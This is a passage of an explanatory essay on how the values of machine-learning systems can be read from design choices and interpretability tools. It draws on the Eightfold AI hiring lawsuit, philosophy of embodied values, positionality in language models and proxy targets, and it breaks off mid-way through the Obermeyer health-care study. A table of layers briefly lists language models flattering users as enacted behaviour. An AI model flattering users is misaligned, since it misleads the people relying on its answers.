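# Reading the values of a machine-learning system from its design choices and with interpretability tools

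## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to judge borrowers and hospitals to flag patients at risk. The people who build a system still decide which data to use, what it should predict and how much each kind of mistake should count, and these choices favour some outcomes and some people over others. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have asked whether anyone can work out afterwards what a given system favours and how it came to do so. They can examine the builders' choices, so far as a record of them survives, and they can examine the trained system itself with interpretability tools. An interpretability tool is any method that helps people understand how a trained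 model produces its outputs.

A lawsuit over hiring software shows why someone might want to know a machine-learning system's values. Around July 2025, Sruti Bhaumik, who had more than ten years' experience in project management, applied for a job at Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. Erin Kistler, who had about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal that December and got no interview. Both employers used software from Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose product gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for a particular job. In January 2026 the two women brought a class action, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), under federal and Californian laws from the 1970s that cover credit reports and background checks. They allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them that they could not see or correct.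 They do not know their scores, and they can allege that Eightfold scored them only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet prove.

Kulp (2026) reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* that Eightfold calls the allegations meritless and denies scraping social media. The company does not dispute that it produces the scores. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the credit-reporting law does not cover software for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the case as open in October and noted that the plaintiffs make a procedural claim and do not directly allege discrimination.

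Suppose Bhaumik could ask the company what it built the system to favour. Eightfold AI's *AI-powered talent matching*, an article by one of its engineers, gives part of the answer by listing many of the things the software measures. The software compares the applicant's skills with the job's, once over the whole career and once over recent experience only. It also compares past employers with the hiring company, using an internal map that places Google very close to Microsoft and far from KFC. Another measure, "hireability", estimates whether the applicant is likely to join a company of this kind next. Bhaumik could learn from the article what the engineers thought worth measuring, but not how much any of it counted against her, because no engineer set those amounts by hand.

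### How a model comes to have a rule that nobody wrote

Training determines the amounts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes the usual method, supervised learning, in which an algorithm takes a large set of paired inputs and outputs and returns a model that can predict the output for a new input.

The builders begin with examples. Eightfold has tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a position, each with a known outcome. The builders turn what they know about each pairing into numbers, which are the inputs. They then pick a target, the measurable quantity that the model will learn to predict, such as whether the candidate got the job. They also pick an objective, a formula that turns the gap between the model's predictions and the recorded outcomes into a penalty. The model is itself a formula, full of adjustable numbers that researchers call parameters.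 Training runs the examples through the model, works out the penalty, shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers it, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that make this average small:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ stands for the inputs of example i, yᵢ for its recorded outcome, f for the model, ℓ for the penalty and n for the number of examples. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If a candidate got the job, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model had assigned that outcome a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if it had assigned 0.2. Training therefore adjusts the parameters more in response to the second prediction.

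Training produces a list of parameter values. If a system used three inputs and a simple formula, a person could read its rule off the list. Eightfold's software combines hundreds of features, some of them produced by other trained models, so a person could learn very little from its list. A low penalty also does not guarantee a sensible rule. Lipton gives the example of a set of pictures in which the only orange things are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it may label every orange object a basketball, and it will pass any test that uses similar pictures. Even a complete record of the builders' work would not include that rule.

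To turn a prediction into a decision, someone also has to add a decision rule, such as a cut-off below which nobody reads the application. Eightfold rescales its model's prediction to the range from 0 to 5, rounds it to the nearest half and shows it to recruiters as stars. The employer decides what recruiters do with the stars, though Kistler and Bhaumik allege that recruiters typically review only the highly ranked candidates.

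In Lipton's account, people want to look inside such models when the formal objective does not match the real consequences of using the model. A hiring model ought to serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a function, so it stays out of the formula. Eightfold's article contains a small instance of this mismatch. It describes ranking by "likelihood of success", and a few lines later describes a formula that puts on top the candidates likely to "succeed at securing the job". A reader who wants to know what the score favours needs to know whether the examples recorded who got a job or who was good at it.

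### What makes a choice value-laden

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem for decades, because scientists also make choices that the evidence does not settle. On one definition from that literature, a choice is contingent when someone with the same evidence, methods and resources could reasonably have chosen differently. A contingent choice is value-laden when the reasonable alternatives differ in their potential effects on things people care about.

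Eightfold's second skills comparison, for example, counts only recent experience. The company's engineer explains that it separates a person who used a skill eight years ago from one who uses it today. A reasonable engineer could have left this comparison out, or could have defined "recent" as the last ten years. Including it will probably disadvantage people returning to work after raising children, while leaving it out may advance people whose skills are out of date. The choice is value-laden because neither option is a mistake and each disadvantages different people. Fixing a bug that counted every application twice would not be value-laden, since no reasonable engineer would leave the bug in. Naming the code's variables would not be either, since the names make no difference to any applicant.

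On this definition, choices are the primary carriers of values. A model carries values in a derived sense, when a different choice would have produced a model with different effects. Some philosophers go further and hold that designers can put values into the artefact itself. The definition also leaves out what the engineer was thinking, which many people find odd, since in ordinary speech a value-laden decision is one made for the sake of a value. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, traces a good deal of confusion to this ambiguity and separates four relations that a value can have to a choice. The examples below are from a later handbook chapter by Ward, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, which restricts the term to values other than purely scientific ones such as accuracy.

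- Values can motivate a choice. A biologist studies chestnut blight because it devastated her home town.
- Values can justify a choice, whether or not they motivated it. Peter gives up meat to fit in with his vegetarian friends. Animal welfare is a good reason for what he did, but it was not his reason.
- Someone's holding a value can causally influence a choice, and that someone need not be the person choosing.
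- A choice can have effects on something of value. City commissioners build pickleball courts, and the quarrels over court time wreck the peace of the community.

The causal relation is the least familiar, and Ward gives an example that distinguishes it from the other senses. Keira wants to save money, so she lists the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter and hands the list to her son Randall, who picks the cutest. Frugality shaped Randall's choice, although he never thought about saving money.

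An engineer at a hiring-software firm can easily be in Randall's position. A manager might want a product that appeals to recruiters in a hurry and approve a list of features on that basis. The engineer keeps whichever ones make the predictions more accurate and, if asked about values, will honestly answer that accuracy was the only consideration. But the manager's priorities still shaped the result, and a returning parent may still get a lower score. A vendor who says nobody put any values into the software and an applicant who says it works against people like her may therefore both be right, because the vendor is talking about motives and the applicant about effects. No single kind of evidence is enough to assess both. Asking the engineer can reveal motives but can easily miss the manager's influence, and the effects on applicants have to be measured.

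### Three kinds of transparency

If values get into a system through choices that outsiders cannot see, the obvious remedy is disclosure. A builder could disclose at least three different things, all of which are called "transparency".

Epistemic transparency means showing the grounds for an output and how uncertain it is, so that people can judge for themselves whether to accept it. Most interpretability tools aim at this kind of transparency. Many of them change one input at a time and record how far the prediction moves. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) applies a similar test to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It adapts a method that labour economists use to study human recruiters, puts the language model in the recruiter's place, and examines which parts of a candidate's profile carry a lot of weight, little weight or none in the model's output. Such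 tests show the grounds for an output. Inferring a value from those grounds also requires knowledge about the world, such as who tends to lack recent experience and how a rejection harms them.

Retrospective value transparency means showing which values motivated or influenced the design choices, so it covers Ward's motivational and causal senses. The natural evidence is the design record, which can include statements of purpose, notes on the options the team rejected, and articles like the one by Eightfold's engineer.

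Prospective value transparency concerns how relying on the system is likely to affect things people value, and which values would justify relying on it. Impact testing is the natural evidence here. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the Match Score in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, using roughly 10,000 real pairings of candidates with jobs. They reported an impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable results by that of the best-placed group, so 1 means parity. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with the Match Score, against 0.809 or lower with the best general-purpose language models. For intersectional groups, which combine more than one characteristic, the figures were 0.906 and 0.773. The Match Score was also more accurate, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a measure of the chance that a random candidate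 with the good outcome is ranked above a random one without it.

Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, so the company was evaluating its own product. Even taken at face value, the results are narrow. An impact ratio can reveal a disadvantage only to groups the tester compared, so a system with near-parity by race could still give low scores to returning parents or former KFC employees. The accuracy figure measures agreement with recorded outcomes, whether or not those outcomes were desirable.

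Whatever kind of information a builder discloses, the disclosure must meet three conditions. The first is explicitness, which means the builder knows the information and can put it into words. The other two conditions depend on this one. Openness means the information reaches the right audience, and comprehensibility means that audience can understand and use it.

Eightfold's engineering article is fairly open about the general design but does badly on openness for Bhaumik, who cannot find her own score in it. It explains the system in terms of cosine similarity and embeddings, which suit other engineers better than job applicants. Explicitness is the hardest of the three to meet by good will alone. If nobody at the company can say how the trained model weighs recent skills against past employers, the company cannot disclose it, however candid it wants to be.

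### What would count as a successful reading

Suppose an impact test found that a hiring model ranks parents returning to work low. To read a value out of the system, an investigator would still need to name the right value, attribute it to the right source, and report it in a form the reader can use.

The value is hard to name because the model may be marking down gaps in employment, stale skills or old job titles, which usually occur together. One could check by adding, for example, a recent training course to an otherwise identical application. If the low ranking disappears, "the system penalises career breaks" was the wrong description, even though it fitted the test results.

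The pattern could have several sources. Engineers may have caused it by counting recent experience separately. Recruiters may have passed over returning parents for years, in which case the training examples contain those decisions. Eightfold also lets hiring managers steer the ranking by supplying profiles of ideal candidates, and a manager may have supplied only profiles of people with unbroken careers. Or training may have produced the pattern by combining harmless-looking inputs, which would make it an emergent value, meaning one that arises from training or use without any designer choosing it. The scores could look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ, and so would the person a rejected applicant ought to blame.

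Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, argues that the explanation someone is owed depends on its purpose, the setting and who receives it. She compares COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, with an imaginary program that estimates the risk of cancer. Suppose both rely on the person's postal code. The two explanations then have the same structure, but only the patient's is adequate. A patient can reasonably accept that people from a polluted district get extra screening, while a prisoner who loses parole because of the crime rate in his home district can fairly object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do.

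An explanation can satisfy the person who gets it without being a good one. Sullivan also discusses the short notes Amazon attaches to its recommendations to tell shoppers that people who bought one item also bought another. If a note is meant to build trust or sell goods, Amazon can measure its success by trust or sales, and the note need not accurately describe how the recommendation was produced. A reading of a system's values must be true, and its usability is secondary.

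Whether a finding is usable also depends on who is using it. An engineer can act on the finding that one feature drives the result, and a regulator can act on a difference between groups. An applicant needs something she can correct or contest, or at least take into account before applying again. The Eightfold plaintiffs are asking to see their reports and correct errors. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that because the statute comes from an earlier era, even a court that applied it would secure only limited transparency, probably too little to ensure that the systems are fair. An applicant who saw her file could correct a wrong job title but still not know whether high scores go to people who do the job well or to people recruiters have tended to pick.

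## What it takes for a system to have a value

Kistler and Bhaumik want to know what Eightfold's score favours. Their question assumes that software can favour something, which some philosophers deny because they think only people have values. Others hold that designers can put a value into an object, that an object's value depends on what it enables people to do, or that values arise only in the dealings between people and their tools. Anyone who wants to read a system's values has to choose among these views, at least provisionally, because the choice determines whether to look for evidence with the builders, in the trained model, or in the office where a recruiter uses it.

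### Neutrality

In a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes illustrate the neutrality thesis with a slogan of the American National Rifle Association, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". On this view, people use guns for good and bad ends, but the goodness or badness lies in the use, not in the gun. Many people outside philosophy find this obvious, but philosophers rarely argue for it explicitly. Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the one clear exception.

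Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs Pitt's argument that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, Pitt argues, people would be able to identify those values by observing the artefacts, and they cannot. On the blueprint of a road bridge, for example, a reader can point to the number that gives the bridge's height above the road, but the blueprint is full of numbers, including the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one of them as a value. Nor can the reader find a value in the finished bridge, which consists of bricks and stones. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career.

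A trained model seems to suit Pitt's argument even better than a blueprint does. Nobody can point to the parameter in a hiring model that is the preference for unbroken careers. Miller replies that scientific observation also takes more than looking. Without a theory to interpret it, J. J. Thomson's evidence for the electron was little more than the odd behaviour of water drops near charged plates. We can likewise identify a value by reasoning about what an object's features are for. Miller also argues that a value can be present without being noticeable. Some cities fit benches with high bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down, and the bars work partly because most passers-by never think about them.

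Pitt does allow that technology carries values in a trivial sense. Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a much cheaper new one. How much evidence of safety they demand before switching depends on how they weigh cost against safety, and the ceiling reflects that weighing. Pitt argues that every human decision involves such weighing, so the ceiling reveals nothing special about technology. Miller answers that objects outlast decisions. The builders of the New York subway did not provide for disabled passengers, and providing for them now would mean digging up much of the system. Software can also last for decades. In 2016 the computers controlling the American nuclear arsenal still dated from the 1970s and ran on eight-inch floppy disks. The people who write such programs usually leave long before the programs go out of use, but the priorities they built in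 continue to have effects.

If Pitt is right, the values to look for are those of the people who chose the target, those who bought the system and those who act on its scores. A design record is then good evidence, and the trained model is at best a clue. Pitt welcomes this result because it stops people from blaming machines for what they themselves do. Miller points out that calling technology neutral also lets people escape blame, as when arms dealers say they sell neutral tools. A software vendor could likewise call its scores neutral and leave employers to answer for the rejections.

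### Design plus effect

Van de Poel and Kroes concede to Pitt that no artefact has a value regardless of its surroundings, and they doubt that mere usefulness is a value, since the fact that a knife cuts well gives nobody a reason to cut anything. But they argue that an object can have a value that people care about for its own sake, provided it has that value through its relation to human purposes. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and using it properly promotes the value because of that design.

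A sea dike embodies the value of safety because engineers build it to keep people safe from floods and its design does keep them safe. Its function, protection from flooding, is almost the same thing as its value, safety from flooding. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue, because nobody designed it for killing and its instructions for use do not include killing. A pacemaker meant to improve a patient's well-being does not embody that value if it is so badly designed that it fails to do so.

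A recommender system, which picks the next video or article for each user, is an awkward case for this account. Suppose its designers want only to serve customers, but the program steadily shows people opinions they already hold until they live in echo chambers. The harm is systematic, but nobody designed the program to cause it, so on this account the program does not embody disrespect or untruth. Defenders could avoid that conclusion by dropping the design condition, but then a bread knife would embody killing, and every object would embody every value and disvalue that someone might realise by misusing it. They propose instead that once a harm has become systematic, the designers acquire a duty to redesign the system. Until they do, the recommender fails to embody respect and truth, but it still does not embody disrespect or untruth.

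The difference doesn't help a person in the echo chamber. It also matters more for machine learning than for knives, because training produces much behaviour that no designer planned. On this account, if Eightfold's engineers never meant to disadvantage returning parents, the software does not embody that disadvantage, even if it gives every returning parent a low score. The company could correctly deny having built in such a value without having measured anything.

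The account is more useful for working out what has gone wrong. Designers' aims may fail, and results may reflect misuse or bad luck, so neither is a good guide to a system on its own. One fatal crash, for example, does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe by design. Embodied value is distinct from both aims and results. It is what the design itself promotes when the system is used properly. If a hiring score does what its designers intended but recruiters misuse it by never reading applications rated below four stars, the remedy is to change how recruiters use it. If the score itself defeats the designers' aim, they have to change the design.

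An investigator who accepts this account needs a record of what the designers wanted, a test of what the system does, and some evidence that connects the two. The connection is easy to see in a dike, but training may not give a model what its designers wanted. Engineers might add a measure of recent skills to favour up-to-date candidates, but training might give that measure almost no weight. Their notes would then describe a value that the model lacks. To establish the connection, they would have to train a second model without the measure and compare how the two models score candidates.

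### Inferring a purpose from an object

Designers often leave no notes, so inferring their purposes from the object may be the only way to learn them. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner described what became the standard example. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses above the Long Island parkways extraordinarily low so that buses could not pass beneath them, which kept Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, from reaching the beaches. Winner began with the bridges themselves, wondering whether there was any reason for them to be so low. He also quoted another planner, Lee Koppleman, who had remarked that Moses "made sure that buses would never be able to use" the parkways.

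The story became a standard example, but Bernward Joerges disputed the history in 1999, and so did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper. Miller takes no side and treats the story as true for the sake of argument. He then offers a general principle for reading values from objects. An object may be said to embody a value if a function is laden with that value, the object needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

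The last condition is very hard to meet for a bridge. A low bridge needs less material than a high one, and a designer may think it looks better in a park. If the law already barred buses and lorries from a road, a builder would have no reason to pay for extra height. The low bridges also would not have the effect Winner described, because the law would already be keeping the buses out. No one could tell which explanation is right by measuring the bridges, so without Koppleman's testimony or something like it, Winner's case shows only that they were low.

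Critics of the design condition argue that people cannot tell from an object alone what its maker intended. A carpenter may choose wood to save money, to buy locally, to make the object pleasant to touch or to avoid a hazardous material, and the finished object looks the same in each case. A manufacturer can also copy a prototype exactly but want quite different things from it, so two identical objects can be made with different intentions. Software is trivial to copy exactly, so a company can download a published model and use it for something its makers never considered, and nobody could tell this from the file.

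Sometimes the inference is secure. Miller draws on the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in the Nazi death camps. These had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, to speed up the work. They had no ornament and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. No innocent purpose explains all these features together. Most evidence about software is more like the evidence about the bridges. In a widely watched video from 2009, an HP camera follows a white woman's face but fails to follow a black man's. Miller thinks such failures may reveal the makers' tacit racist judgements about what their users need. The video establishes the failure, but the makers could have caused it by consciously neglecting black customers, or by testing the camera on their colleagues and never asking who was missing. An investigator would need the test records to tell which.

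Some designers write down their purposes. Miller mentions a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program, whose design documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Such documents establish what the designers intended, but someone still has to check whether girls who use the environment gain autonomy.

### Systems that change after their designers have finished

Unlike a dike, which does not change its own shape in response to the waves, some AI systems adjust their behaviour as they receive new information. On the design-plus-effect account, a system "disembodies" a value it once embodied if it adapts so that it no longer promotes that value under normal circumstances.

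Suppose a company designs a hiring tool to assess career-changers fairly, tests it and finds that it does. The tool then updates itself every week from the choices of the recruiters who use it. If the recruiters keep passing over career-changers, the tool may learn to rank them low. After a year, the design documents would still show what the designers wanted and the test would still show how the first version behaved, but neither would describe the tool now in use. Designers can limit how far a system may adapt, or monitor it and redesign it when it drifts. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release cannot drift in this way, although its owner can replace it with a retrained version under the same name.

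The same adaptability could also help to preserve a value. A system that adjusts to new circumstances might keep including career-changers when the job market shifts, where a fixed rule would fail. Whether adaptation preserves or undermines the value depends on what the system learns from. The account therefore distinguishes systems designed around an explicit set of values from systems that learn their values from their surroundings. The second kind embodies no values at first and may pick up bad ones as easily as good ones.

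Most machine learning is closer to learning from surroundings, so on this account many of the tendencies people worry about in trained models are emergent values rather than embodied ones. These include tendencies that researchers have produced by accident in experiments on language models. This is an odd result because the account was meant to explain how designers can put values into technology.

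### Affordances

Other philosophers drop the design condition. They start from the concept of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the same bench may afford sitting to only one of them. An affordance therefore depends on both the object and the user, but not on whether anyone is using the object, so an empty chair still affords sitting.

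On the affordance account, an artefact embodies a positive value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An AK-47 enables people to kill easily, so it embodies a negative value, even on an uninhabited planet. We can judge this without knowing what its designer was thinking. The account also allows an artefact's values to change over time. For example, portable cassette players acquired a significance their designers had not planned when people used them to play religious sermons. Defenders of the design condition can accommodate some of these cases by saying that users who invent a new use and teach it to others have redesigned the object, but this explanation still requires somebody's intention, unlike the affordance account.

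Objects afford too many things for an affordance alone to show that an object embodies a value. In a comic short film, a murderer kills his victim with a spoon over many years. A spoon therefore technically affords killing, and if that were enough, a spoon and a rifle would embody the same disvalue. Proponents reply that circumstances matter, and that a rifle makes killing likely to succeed in a wide range of them. One refinement grades affordances by their force. Applying it to a trained model requires measuring how readily the model produces a given result, for whom and under what conditions. Impact tests, such as those on the Match Score, try to measure this.

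Of the views so far, this one gives the strongest support to reading values from the trained system itself, and the finding holds even if the company never intended the result. But the definition concerns the abilities of users, and the user of hiring software is the employer, not the applicant. The employer gains the ability to rank thousands of people without reading their applications. Whether that ability is welcome depends on how it affects people like Bhaumik, so an investigator has to look beyond the user to see the harm. The account can also establish that a system makes it easy to overlook returning parents, but not whether the engineers, the old recruiting decisions or the hiring manager's chosen examples are responsible.

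### Values between people and technology

The accounts so far concern whether a value belongs to the object or to its makers. Proponents of relational accounts reject that choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Don Ihde, whose approach is called postphenomenology, described technology as a mediator between people and the world, and Peter-Paul Verbeek extended this idea to morality. On Verbeek's view, a gun changes the situation before anyone fires it, by making the person who holds it a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim. When someone is shot, he attributes the agency to the combination of person and gun.

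Star ratings may similarly mediate a recruiter's work. A recruiter who sees half a star before opening an application may treat a career gap as a warning when she would have ignored it under five stars. To find out, someone would have to watch recruiters at work or ask them about it, because studying the model or the recruiter's private opinions would not show this effect. Recruiters' answers might also differ. Miller raises this problem with Verbeek's gun example. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger. Accounts of experience can show how a technology affects some of its users, but a few accounts are not enough to support a claim about the technology in general.

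Some science and technology scholars who write about "co-production", the view that technology and society continually shape each other, object to the idea that values can be embedded in AI. They argue that values are things people consider important and keep reinterpreting. For example, a company with a long, unread privacy policy understands privacy differently from the activists who call such policies a sham. A string of ones and zeros, so they think, cannot contain values. Even a variable that records gender as 0 or 1 does so only because people have agreed on what the digits stand for.

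Their main example comes from an experiment by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who placed an advertisement for jobs in science and technology on a social network. They designed the advertisement to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Each time a user loaded a page, an algorithm ran an auction among advertisers, taking into account their bids and the likelihood that the user would click. Many advertisers wanted to sell products to young women, so showing the advertisement to them cost more. The preference for men came from both the auction rule and the market for women's attention, so nobody could have found it by reading the code alone.

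This is good evidence against treating code as the whole system. It is weaker evidence against embodied values, because a designer who knew the prices could have predicted the outcome from the auction rule and changed the rule to prevent it. Defenders of embodied values can also describe AI systems as combinations of software, people and institutions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the artefact, given its normal surroundings, has the value or only the whole arrangement does. Both sides would agree that an investigator should study the auction and the advertisers as well as the program.

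In *One and the Same*, Jesse Josua Benjamin (2019) applies the relational approach to machine learning and argues that the technical, design and ethical sides of interpretability cannot be separated. He grants that engineers and designers have considerable power over the values of the systems that govern people's access to the world, but adds that anyone who assesses or designs such systems should also consider "distributed hybrid reasoning" and "emergent values". In hiring, for example, reasoning might be distributed among a model that ranks the candidates, a recruiter who decides how far down the list to read, and a manager whose choice of ideal candidates changes the ranking. The eventual preference for one kind of applicant would then not be located in any single step.

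Benjamin and Müller-Birn (2019), in *Materializing Interpretability*, suggest that existing notions of interpretability may fit poorly with how meaning emerges in algorithmic systems. They draw on earlier work in which they interviewed a developer in detail to understand the decision-making in one system. Such an interview can recover reasoning that the code and documentation don't preserve. But it recovers only one participant's reasoning, and a developer may know very little about what happens in the recruiter's office.

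### Positionality

Critics of AI systems speak of bias more often than of values. A bias is a deviation from a standard. For a hiring score, the law or a statistical measure can supply that standard, such as equal rates of favourable results between groups. But there is no agreed standard for how a chatbot should explain a strike or write a story about a marriage. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a different term for language models, "positionality". It cites a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of bias.

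Positionality comes from feminist theories of knowledge, which hold that people always know and speak from a social position. Researchers in several fields publish statements of their own position so that readers can take it into account. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that users treat a language model's output as if someone were speaking, often with more trust than it deserves, so it makes sense to ask where the speech comes from. They do not think that the models are people or accountable speakers. Vendors tend to present their models as neutral, speaking from nowhere in particular. One philosopher has suggested instead that models might offer a view from everywhere, because they absorb the writing of so many kinds of people. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a company always trains on a particular selection of text and has particular people rate the answers.

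At each layer of a system, they separate the position of the model's creators, the behaviour the creators intend, and the behaviour the model enacts. The table gives four of the layers. A system prompt consists of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user types anything.

| Layer | Creators | Intended behaviour | Enacted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | People who write the software that collects and filters text | Rules for inclusion, sometimes with a published datasheet | Political leanings that follow the text; loss of dialects |
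| Later training | Raters, safety teams | Published specifications and "constitutions" | Trade-offs between values; flattery of the user |
| System prompt | Product teams and business customers | Identity, values and style, mostly kept secret | The model's earlier position persisting under a requested persona |
| Conversation | The user, with a purpose and some degree of skill | The stance or role the user asks for | Drift, persuasion, abandoned roles |

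These columns only partly match van de Poel and Kroes's distinction between intended, embodied and realised value. Enacted behaviour includes whatever a model does, whether or not it is used properly, so it combines embodied and realised value. The column for creators also includes unintended influence, which their account lacks. A rater's background can affect which answers the rater prefers, and so affect the model, without the rater intending it. This is the causal relation in Ward's example of Keira, Randall and the shelter dogs.

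The matrix also makes it easier to see who discloses what. Murray-Rust and colleagues find statements of intended behaviour at every layer they examine, though many amount to claims of neutrality. Statements about creators mostly concern people with little power, such as raters and users, while vendors speak only in general terms about company values. Most of the evidence about enacted behaviour comes from outside audits. In one audit they cite, the framing of the question explained about 90% of the variation in a model's answers to a political questionnaire. A report that a model "is left-wing" may therefore reflect the questionnaire more than the model, unless the tester varied the framing.

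Murray-Rust and colleagues acknowledge an ethical objection to their proposal: the concept was developed to explain why marginalised people receive too little credit for what they know, and it is now being used to describe corporate products. They answer that the same tools can diagnose too much credibility. A more practical difficulty is that showing a model has a position does not show that it wrongs anyone. An applicant who learns that a model reflects the viewpoint of large American employers still needs a standard on which to base a complaint, and the language of bias provides one when a law forbids unequal treatment. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that the language of bias works well for such decision systems, but point out that somebody had to choose the standard there too.

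Their distinction between intention and enactment is useful whichever word one prefers. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, used a filter to remove harmful material, but it also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. The filter's rules show what the makers wanted to remove, but someone had to examine the deleted pages to learn what was actually removed.

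## Choosing the data and the quantity to predict

A model learns from a table of past cases, with a row for each person and a column for the target. The team building the model may want to predict who will be a good employee or which patients need help, but employers and hospitals don't record these things directly. The team therefore has to choose a stand-in from existing measurements or pay someone to measure something new.

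Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Nobody has measured how personable past employees were, so the employer uses sales figures instead and defines a "good" applicant as one with high predicted sales. The employer could also have asked managers to rate old applications for teamwork, which would be closer to the goal but would bring in the managers' prejudices. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) considers a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

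A target such as punctuality can disadvantage a group because it is unevenly spread across groups. Passi and Barocas describe two other ways a target can do this. The target may be less accurate for some people than for others, as when police forces use arrests as a measure of crime. Or the available inputs may predict the target less well for some people, so the model makes more mistakes about them.

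### A chain of substitutes

One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American company, and they describe a project there. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team turned "quality" into a column of data in four steps, and could reasonably have chosen differently at each step.

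1. Some staff judged a lead by the applicant's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and took this to mean an applicant whom the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the team decided to predict which dealer would finance which applicant. It could have ignored these differences and predicted whether an applicant would get a loan anywhere.
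3. Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The team could have waited for better data, but it looked for a substitute and chose the applicant's credit score.
4. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped because different suppliers had drawn them differently. Market research and word of mouth suggested that applicants above 500 were much likelier to get a loan. The target became whether the score was above 500.

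The models did little better than chance on applicants near the cut-off, the company decided not to buy more data, and the project stopped. If it had succeeded, the last two steps would have mattered a great deal to applicants. The plan to match people with dealers would have sent someone with a score of 450 to the dealer most likely to lend, while under the 500 rule that person might have reached no dealer. But matching would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which concern is more serious, and the team never explicitly debated the question.

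CarCorp's way of working does not seem unusual. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. The study found that people start from the data they have and try one target after another. They rarely start from a concept and design a measurement for it. They want the target to be valid, meaning that it measures what they care about, but also simple, predictable, cheap and easy to move to another site. They often compromised on validity. One interviewee decided whether a project should go ahead by using a fixed cut-off for predictive performance, which, unlike validity, can be expressed as a single number. The cut-off was 0.7 on the measure on which Eightfold's Match Score got 0.85. Another wanted to predict the complications of diabetes,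 found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the laboratory results already in the table. That project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

A target can also be clever but questionable. The interviewee with the 0.7 cut-off wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students, so he or she predicted their school grades from their test scores and counted those with lower grades than predicted as having a poor work ethic. Some evidence supported the measure. In an introductory class, the students it flagged were more willing than others to copy homework, and the predictions matched later dropout. But a student who spent every evening looking after a sick parent could have the same gap between scores and grades.

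### Health-care cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals run programs that give extra nurses and appointments to patients with complex health needs. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide which patients to offer them to. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied software of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The product used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the program automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol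 them.

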